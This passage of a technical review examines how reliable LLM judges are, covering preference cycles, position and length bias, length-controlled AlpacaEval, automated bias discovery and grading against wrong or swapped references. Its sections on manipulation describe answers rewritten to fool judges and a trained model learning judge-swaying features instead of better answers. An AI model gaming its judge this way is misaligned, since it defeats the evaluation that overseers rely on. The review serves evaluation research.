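W has the highest win rate, but it was only compared with Z, the weakest model. X is three times as strong as Y, and Y is three times as strong as Z, so X is nine times as strong as Z, while W is only four times as strong as Z. The formula therefore predicts that X would beat W in 9/13 of comparisons, or about 69%, although the two were never compared directly. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. It would fail if W were good at the questions that X gets wrong.

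When every pair of models is compared equally often, ranking them by Bradley-Terry strength or by win rate gives the same order. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) ranked eight summarization systems both ways, and for each of four judges, the two rankings agreed equally well with the human ranking.

### When comparison works better than scoring

*Who can we trust?* (2026) repeats a common view that pairwise verdicts are more stable and closer to human judgments than absolute scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100 and also compared the two answers directly. Landesberg checked the results of both methods against a stored reference score for each answer.

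| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, without ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that a judge achieves. A judge that picks at random recovers 0%, and one that always picks the better answer recovers 100%.

Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers of similar quality often got the same one. The scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could often tell apart answers it had scored the same. Both percentages are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one.

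Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in 2023. They turned GPT-4's separate scores into preferences, which agreed with people 85% of the time without ties, the same rate as its direct comparisons. With ties included, agreement was 60% for the scores and 66% for the comparisons.

The advantage of comparing pairs disappeared when Landesberg had judges pick the best of four answers and accounted for the number of tokens used. Judging four answers takes four scores but six pairwise comparisons. Comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

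Pairwise comparison also seems easier to manipulate than absolute scoring. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested features that sway a judge without improving the answer. Adding them flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for absolute scores. This matters most when developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to produce these features instead of better answers.

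### Preference cycles

A judge might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a cycle, and no ranking of the three answers fits all three verdicts. Three comparisons can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples on average.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure cycles with the coefficient of consistency, a statistic that Kendall and Smith introduced for human judges:

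$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of cyclic triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. Five answers form ten triples, of which at most five can be cyclic, so a single cyclic triple gives a coefficient of $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. The calculation needs no human labels.

Studies from 2026 found different rates of cycles, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of the tested triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Its test leaves out some triples that can't be cycles, which raises the rates. Gupta and Kumar found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples when four somewhat older judges compared the coherence of news summaries.

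Gupta and Kumar stress that despite these low averages, many documents had at least one cycle (33% to 50% for coherence and up to 67% for other criteria). But each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples, so even rare cycles will turn up in many documents. For Llama 3.1 70B, 0.8% of triples were cycles. If each triple independently had that chance of being a cycle, 36% of documents would contain one, and 33% did. The result for Mistral Small is more worrying, because 17 of the 56 triples in its worst document were cycles, which is more than coin flips would produce on average.

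Many cycles may come from comparing answers of similar quality. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work that found cycles were more common among such answers. Zarei and colleagues counted cycles only in triples of summaries where all three verdicts stayed the same after they swapped the order of the summaries. At most 1.7% of these triples were cycles. However, only 15% to 46% of all triples met this condition, so the low rate describes the easier cases.

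*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains that cycles can also arise when a judge applies different standards on different runs. Suppose a judge ranks three answers from best to worst by accuracy in a third of its runs (A, B, C), by clarity in another third (B, C, A) and by detail in the rest (C, A, B). Each run's ranking is coherent, but over all runs A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

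A judge without cycles can still produce a different ranking on every run, so anyone who relies on its rankings has to check for both problems. Pokharel and colleagues had three models prioritize people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run.

### Position bias and the swap test

To test for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place, researchers present the same pair twice, with the order swapped. Take the correct answer "The novel by Mary Shelley came out in 1818" and the longer answer with the wrong date, 1816. If the judge has to pick one, there are four possible results:

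| Correct answer first | Wrong answer first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the first | Picks the second | The correct answer wins both times |
| Picks the second | Picks the first | The wrong answer wins both times |
| Picks the first | Picks the first | The verdict follows the first position |
| Picks the second | Picks the second | The verdict follows the second position |

In the last two rows, the judge's choice of the better answer changes, which researchers call a position flip. The second row shows that a judge can pass the test and still give the wrong verdict.

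Checking whether a judge's choice flips when the answers are swapped doubles the number of judge calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) proposes avoiding the second call by predicting flips from the judge's internal activations while it reads the answers in one order. For all four judges tested, a simple linear classifier predicted flips better than a baseline without activations. The method requires access to the judge's internals, which developers don't have for most commercial judges.

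In the study by Zarei and colleagues, judges forced to choose between two summaries changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the summaries were swapped. The position they favoured depended on where the article stood in the prompt. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on only 1%. With the article after the summaries, it picked the second in both orders on 26% and the first on 7%. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Describing a judge as "biased towards the first answer" can therefore be wrong when the prompt layout changes.

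The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions. On 50 of them its verdict doesn't depend on the order, and X wins 35 of these. On the other 50 it always picks the first answer. X would then win 85% of the comparisons if it always came first and 35% if it always came second. Averaging both orders gives 60%.

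Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the advantage of position, but it doesn't show which answer was better on the 50 questions where the verdict flipped. Each of these counts as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate from 70% on the stable questions to 60% overall. The more often a judge flips, the smaller the measured gap between the same two systems. Averaging also doesn't correct length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Judging each pair once, in random order, removes the position advantage on average with half as many judgments, but individual verdicts still depend on the order.

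Adding a tie option doesn't reliably reduce disagreement between the two orders on its own. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to the plain prompt, total disagreement rose in six of eight combinations. Outright reversals mostly became rarer, but many judges now chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Grading four criteria separately without a tie option also raised disagreement, in seven of the eight combinations. Adding both the tie option and an instruction to analyse the summaries in writing first cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with separate grading alone. This full method produced less disagreement than the plain prompt without ties in seven combinations, but more for GPT-4o-mini with the article first (36% against 28%). With the full method, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and more than half ended in a tie both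 times. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell how many of those ties were right.

### Length bias and the AlpacaEval correction

Length bias, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality, is harder to measure than position bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by lengthening 23 answers without adding information. They had GPT-4 reword the numbered list in each answer, then put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

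Zarei and colleagues studied length in ordinary summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. They then had the models revise their summaries until a word counter confirmed that each was close to 10% of its article's length. This reduced the average difference to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs. The drop suggests that length matters a great deal, but part of the drop may come from content that the models added or removed while revising.

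Another approach is to correct the verdicts afterwards. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 instructions, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In its 2024 version, both the baseline and the judge were GPT-4 Turbo. A model could raise its win rate a lot by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's standard answers with answers it gave when asked to be concise or detailed. Its win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed.

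Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The terms $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ stand for the general quality of the model and the baseline. On their own they would give a Bradley-Terry model in which $\theta$ is the logarithm of a model's strength. The middle term contains the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation (sd). The tanh function flattens out for large values, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the fifth hundred. The last term adjusts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$.

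After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.76. The predicted probability of a win is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. Without the length term it drops to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model now ranks below the baseline instead of above it.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate under the different instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. These results are for 2024 models, and even for those the correction was incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) got corrected win rates between 23% and 29% for the same model just by asking for different lengths. The regression also can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the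 effect of what the extra text contained. If a model's longer answers really are better, the regression may attribute some of that improvement to length.

### Searching for biases without a name

Researchers test for position and length bias because they already suspect them. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for other biases. It starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer so that it appeals to one of the biases but stays wrong. The judge then compares the two answers and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong answer, it must explain its reasoning further, and the teacher looks for new biases in these explanations.

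To test a new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the bias is added to the list, and the next round begins. Biases found this way include a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that copy the source's exact wording.

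The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points. This figure is probably too high, because a bias counted if it raised the error rate at all, and the researchers measured the average effect on the same questions they had used to select the biases. An error rate measured on about 620 pairs has a standard error of two percentage points, so some biases may have counted by chance.

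The rewritten answers were also longer. Lai and colleagues conclude that length wasn't the main cause of the errors, but their own test on RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, casts doubt on this:

| Error rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten answers | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten answers, cut to about the original length | 27.9% | 36.1% |

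Shortening the answers removed most of the effect. Either length caused most of the additional errors, or the cuts removed the biased passages and left the answers visibly unfinished. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same method produced JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 harder pairs whose rewritten answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals. GPT-4o chose wrongly on 74.7% of them, and four of five strong models did no better than guessing. These error rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong regardless of which answer came first. Still, the results show that biases found in a weaker model can mislead much stronger ones.

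### An audit of 21 judges

The broadest recent test of pairwise judges is the audit by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. Here are some of the results, with position bias, flip rate and test-retest reliability (a judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs) measured on MT-Bench:

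| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias | Flip rate | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.988 |
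| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.992 |

On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Ties can explain this gap, because exact match leaves out the pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. Chance agreement is too small to explain it.

Suppose people call 25% of the pairs ties, and the judge matches 85% of their verdicts on the other pairs but only 10% of the ties. Overall agreement is then 66%, the same as GPT-4's in 2023. If the judge calls 5% of all pairs ties, kappa is about 0.47.

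Results on RewardBench, which has no ties, support this explanation. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one-half, so kappa should be twice the exact match minus one. For GPT-4o's exact match of 0.883, that gives a kappa of 0.77, and the paper reports 0.745. The low kappa values on MT-Bench therefore seem to come mostly from disagreement about ties. A developer who only needs to know which of two clearly different answers is better can worry less about those low values.

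The ranking of the judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. According to the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks, but its table puts Opus fourth on RewardBench. Some of the changes in rank mean little, because the kappa values on MT-Bench are so close that a tiny difference can change a judge's rank. Llama's fall is more serious, because a kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench, where questions have objectively correct answers, makes it a poor choice for checking correctness, however well it matches people's preferences.

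Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also the two most repeatable judges. The researchers call this a paradox, though a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Minimax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but 18% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a low average bias doesn't make individual verdicts reliable.

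The bias figures don't quite fit the paper's definition, which is the distance between 0.5 and position A's share of wins. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives each position one win, so only flips can move this share away from 0.5. Ignoring ties, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate. That limit is about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B, but the paper reports 0.192. The researchers may have used the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice as large, or counted ties in a way that raised the figure. If they used the difference, the figures should be halved, and neither Qwen nor Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeds the paper's 0.10 threshold for severe bias. Qwen's flip rates don't depend on this formula and are still high, at 19% on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench.

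A judge's position bias also doesn't carry over to other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in the audit. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare news summaries, 908 of its results depended on the order. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-5.4 had one of the larger biases in the audit, at 0.083, but it was the only one of eight judges without a clear order effect in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertising. Developers therefore need to run the swap test on their own task.

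The audit measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is too weak to support Norman and colleagues' suggestion that validation no longer needs to focus on length bias under standard pairwise prompts. The measure doesn't hold quality fixed, so if the longer answers in the sample were slightly worse, their lower quality could offset a bias towards length and leave no correlation. Zarei and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 on summaries before they controlled length, and two of their four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, were also in the audit.

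The audit also tested many of the newer judges in an unusual state. To keep conditions similar, their built-in reasoning was switched off where possible and otherwise kept very short. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and it still had a small reasoning budget. The other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, ran without reasoning, so the prediction remains largely untested.

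## Grading against a reference answer

A judge that receives a reference answer along with the question only has to decide whether the candidate answer agrees with the reference. The method suits questions with one right answer, but even for those questions the prompt has to define agreement, and a wrong reference can produce wrong grades.

### The SimpleQA grader

Many developers use the grading prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for question answering. The prompt has three grades. An answer is "correct" if it contains all the important information in the reference and doesn't contradict it. An answer that contradicts the reference is "incorrect", even with a hedge such as "I think". An answer that leaves out important information but contradicts nothing is "not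 attempted". This third grade separates models that admit they don't know from models that make something up.

The prompt illustrates these rules with answers about the names of Barack Obama's children. Here is how they would apply to "Who wrote Frankenstein, and when did it first appear?", with the reference "Mary Shelley, 1818":

| Candidate answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary Shelly, 1818, but I'd have to check" | Correct | Typos and hedges don't matter |
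| "Mary Shelley, in 1816" | Incorrect | The year contradicts the reference |
| "Mary Shelley, but I don't know the year" | Not attempted | The year is missing |
| "Mary Shelley" | Unclear | The definitions and the examples point to different grades |
| "Mary Shelley, in 1818, when she was 25" | Unclear | She was 20, but the reference has no age |

"Mary Shelley" alone is hard to grade because the prompt lists "Malia" alone as an incorrect answer about Obama's two daughters. "Malia" is incomplete but doesn't obviously contradict anything, so it seems closer to the prompt's definition of "not attempted".

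Extra wrong details are even harder to grade. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because the third name contradicts a complete list of two. But the prompt also accepts an answer that adds the daughters' birthdays, which aren't in the reference. If a birthday were wrong, the judge could detect the error only from its own knowledge, and the prompt has no clear rule for that case. A long answer can therefore contain several errors and still pass.

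Under the grading prompt's rule for numbers, an answer must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", then 124k and 115k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted. A later example, meant to show that an answer may leave out the unit, breaks this rule by accepting 1.75 for a reference of 1.73 m.

The prompt has no rule for formulas beyond a general instruction that only meaning matters. If the reference is $x^2 - 1$ and the candidate answer is $(x-1)(x+1)$, the judge has to work out that the two are equal. A program that compares the text would mark the answer wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a milder version of this problem in *JudgeBench*, where their automatic checkers rejected correct solutions over small formatting differences. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the same solutions regardless of format and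 threw out every case where it disagreed with the checker.

When a reference answer is out of date, a judge that follows its prompt will fail correct answers and pass outdated ones. For example, astronomers knew of 82 moons of Saturn in 2020 and 274 in 2025, so a judge using a 2020 reference in 2025 would fail a model that answers 274 and pass one that answers 82.

### Partial answers

Judges agree with people quite well on whether an answer is right. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, a Qwen3-32B judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. But the annotators saw the same reference answers as the judge, so the result shows that they and the judge mostly interpreted those references in the same way. Agreement would be just as high if the references contained mistakes.

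Model judges agree with people less often when an answer is only partly right. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) used three grades (correct, incomplete and incorrect) and tested two judges from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Under a lenient count that accepted both "correct" and "incomplete" as a match, Claude agreed with people on 83.9% of 330 answers and Llama on 84.4%. Under a strict count, agreement fell to 68.7% for Claude and 54.2% for Llama, a large difference that the lenient count had hidden. Similarly, in *SECQUE* (2025), a benchmark for financial analysis, a panel that added up five separate scores was good at recognizing fully correct answers but less good at telling partly correct answers from incorrect ones.

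Vague answers can also make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a judge compare GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes with official answers, and people graded the same answers:

| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but nearly all of its errors were correct answers marked wrong. It often rejected answers that were consistent with the reference but less specific. GPT-4o's accuracy is 72.0% by the human labels and only 62.1% by the judge's. A model that writes short answers would probably lose more points than one that writes long ones, so these errors could change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

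### Grading without a reference

Without a reference, the judge has to work out the right answer itself or rely on the one it is grading. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes judges' generous ratings to the lack of a reference, because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions. It compared answers from two small models in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. When it had to solve the problem before grading (see the next section), the number fell to six, though it sometimes copied a candidate's mistake into its own solution. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate request, without seeing the candidates' answers, and added that solution to the judge prompt as a reference,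 which reduced the number of failures to three.

The test covered only 20 verdicts from GPT-4, which is long out of date, but its design is instructive. GPT-4 could have worked out everything in the reference answer itself. The reference helped because GPT-4 wrote it before seeing any wrong answers that could skew its reasoning.

JudgeBench tests the harder situation where the judge sees no reference and may not be able to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions from existing benchmarks and sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o. They kept the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

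*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that relies on the similarity of embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so differences in style were little help. It picked the right answer 47.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that picked one of the two answers at random each time would score 25%, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues describe as random guessing. A guessing judge would score 50% only if it always picked the same answer in both orders.

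Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark appeared. With the same prompt, they were:

| Judge | Score on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

In the 2026 audit by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875 on the JudgeBench pairs, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94% if the correct answer comes first in half of them. The audit may have used a different scoring rule, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the older ones, but JudgeBench is clearly no longer hard for the best judges.

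GPT-4o was at a disadvantage in this test because the pairs come from questions that it answers inconsistently. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

In one comparison, four models solved a set of questions and also judged pairs of answers to them. For three of the four, the overall scores on the two tasks were within about two points of each other, but the gaps in individual subjects could be much larger. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the maths problems and judged 75.0% of the maths pairs correctly. A judge can also get some pairs right by luck, which is much less likely for someone writing a program, so similar overall scores don't mean that solving and judging are equally hard.

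### Questions the judge can't answer

Averages like these don't show whether a judge misgrades answers to the same questions it can't solve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this for each question separately. It used 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new ones about business and finance, written with help from experts in the field. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict.

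Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer. It received no reference, a reference that it had written itself, or one written by a person. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human labels, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it was a candidate:

| Judge | Answered correctly: none | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: none | Own reference | Human reference |
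|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge was much worse on questions that it had answered wrongly, and Phi 4 did slightly worse than chance on them. A reference written by the judge helped on questions the judge could answer, which fits the 2023 result, but on the others it helped no judge and made most of them worse. The human reference closed most of the gap. With good references, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people better than the far stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

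GPT-4o showed the same pattern when it graded one answer at a time without a reference, with a kappa of 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. With a human reference, kappa was lower on the questions it had answered correctly (0.59) than on the rest (0.81). This is probably because the questions it had answered correctly were easier, so most candidates also got them right, and kappa tends to be low when one label dominates.

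The human graders also saw the human-written references, which probably makes the judges that saw the same text look more accurate than they are. But the questions have unambiguous answers and each new reference was checked at least twice, so this can hardly explain an increase from 0.30 to 0.83. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models with a reference could accurately grade answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly.

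These judges all date from 2024. Current models would answer more of the questions correctly, but they would still have the same problem with harder ones. The problem matters most when a weaker model grades a stronger one, because the judge can't answer the questions that distinguish the two.

### Wrong references

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer starts with the right formula, but an arithmetic error leads to an area of 0 and the conclusion that no triangle exists. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relies on this reference will mark every correct answer wrong.

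The judges graded answers against three kinds of reference: wrong ones, ones unrelated to the question, and GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct. Wrong references made the judges reject many correct answers, but unrelated ones did not. A slightly wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. The confirmed GPT-4o answers worked about as well as references written by people, so a developer can have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them.

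In rare cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong, overruled it and graded the answer correctly. When a judge accepted an answer despite a wrong reference, its reasoning usually contained a mistake, such as a claim that the two answers agreed when they didn't.

### Swapping the reference

When a judge overrules the reference answer, the grading improves if the reference is wrong but suffers if the judge is wrong. To study how often judges do this, Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with different ones. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google), PopQA and the science dataset SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

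For each question they replaced the original reference with a false one. In a random swap, the replacement is another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup, Gianluigi Buffon became Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 invented a believable mistake, in this case the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only replacements that the judges themselves considered wrong. GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings:

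| Reference | Candidate answer | Required grade |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |

The required grade depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference, not on who really won the award. The judges used the SimpleQA prompt. Their accuracy with one kind of reference is

$$\text{ACC}_r = \frac{A_r + R_r}{2}$$

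Here $r$ is the kind of reference (original $o$ or swapped $s$), $A_r$ is the share of matching answers that the judge accepts, and $R_r$ is the share of the other answers that it rejects. The main measure is the drop in accuracy when the reference changes:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}_o - \text{ACC}_s$$

With the original references on NQ-Open, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 99.4% of matching answers and rejected 95.7% of the others, for an average of 97.6%. With randomly swapped references, it accepted 54.3% of matching answers and rejected 74.1% of the others, for an average of 64.2%, which is 33.4 points lower.

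A judge with a small gap isn't necessarily good, because one that always answered "incorrect" would have 50% accuracy with both original and swapped references, and so a gap of zero. A judge that ignored the reference and graded by the truth would fall from 100% to 0% after the swap. Accuracy can therefore drop below 50%, as it did on SciQ, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2% after random swaps.

The results of all 13 judges on NQ-Open with random swaps are below. The last two columns break down the accuracy with swapped references:

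| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the matching answer | Rejects the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 98.7% | 91.5% | 98.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.1% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 98.2% | 74.5% | 54.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.0% | 74.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% |
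| GPT-4.1 | 98.3% | 71.1% | 50.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.9% | 69.8% | 74.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 96.7% | 66.4% | 58.1% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.6% | 64.8% | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 91.7% |

Most judges without built-in reasoning failed mainly by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. GPT-4o rejected almost three-quarters of these answers, even though they contained the same name as the reference.

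Lee and colleagues propose that the judges rely on their own knowledge more than on the reference, and two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the gap nearly disappeared, so the judges can follow a false reference when it matches their own answer. Gaps were also larger when the false reference named a famous person, about whom a judge has more knowledge.

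Changing the prompt helped only partly. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to grade by the reference alone cut its gap on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points, and giving it examples with swapped references cut the gap to 33.3. Asking for chain-of-thought reasoning raised the gap to 40.3 with random swaps but lowered it with plausible swaps.

The paper concludes from this that the failure is "a fundamental limitation" of LLM judges, but its own results make that hard to believe. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, with either kind of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9 for the version without reasoning. The three judges with built-in reasoning hold the top three places in the table, while size alone made little difference. The experiments with prompts used only GPT-4o, which had the largest gap on NQ-Open, so they are weak evidence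 about newer judges. Reasoning doesn't solve the problem completely, though. Qwen-3-30B with reasoning still lost 13.8 points on SciQ, and the 4B version lost 40.

Random swaps also exaggerate the danger, because few real references are as implausible as one that gives a goalkeeper award to Joyce John II. With plausible swaps on NQ-Open, Llama-3.3-70B lost only 3.5 points, though GPT-4o still lost 13. Gaps were small for facts that change quickly, where an up-to-date reference is most likely to conflict with a judge's training.

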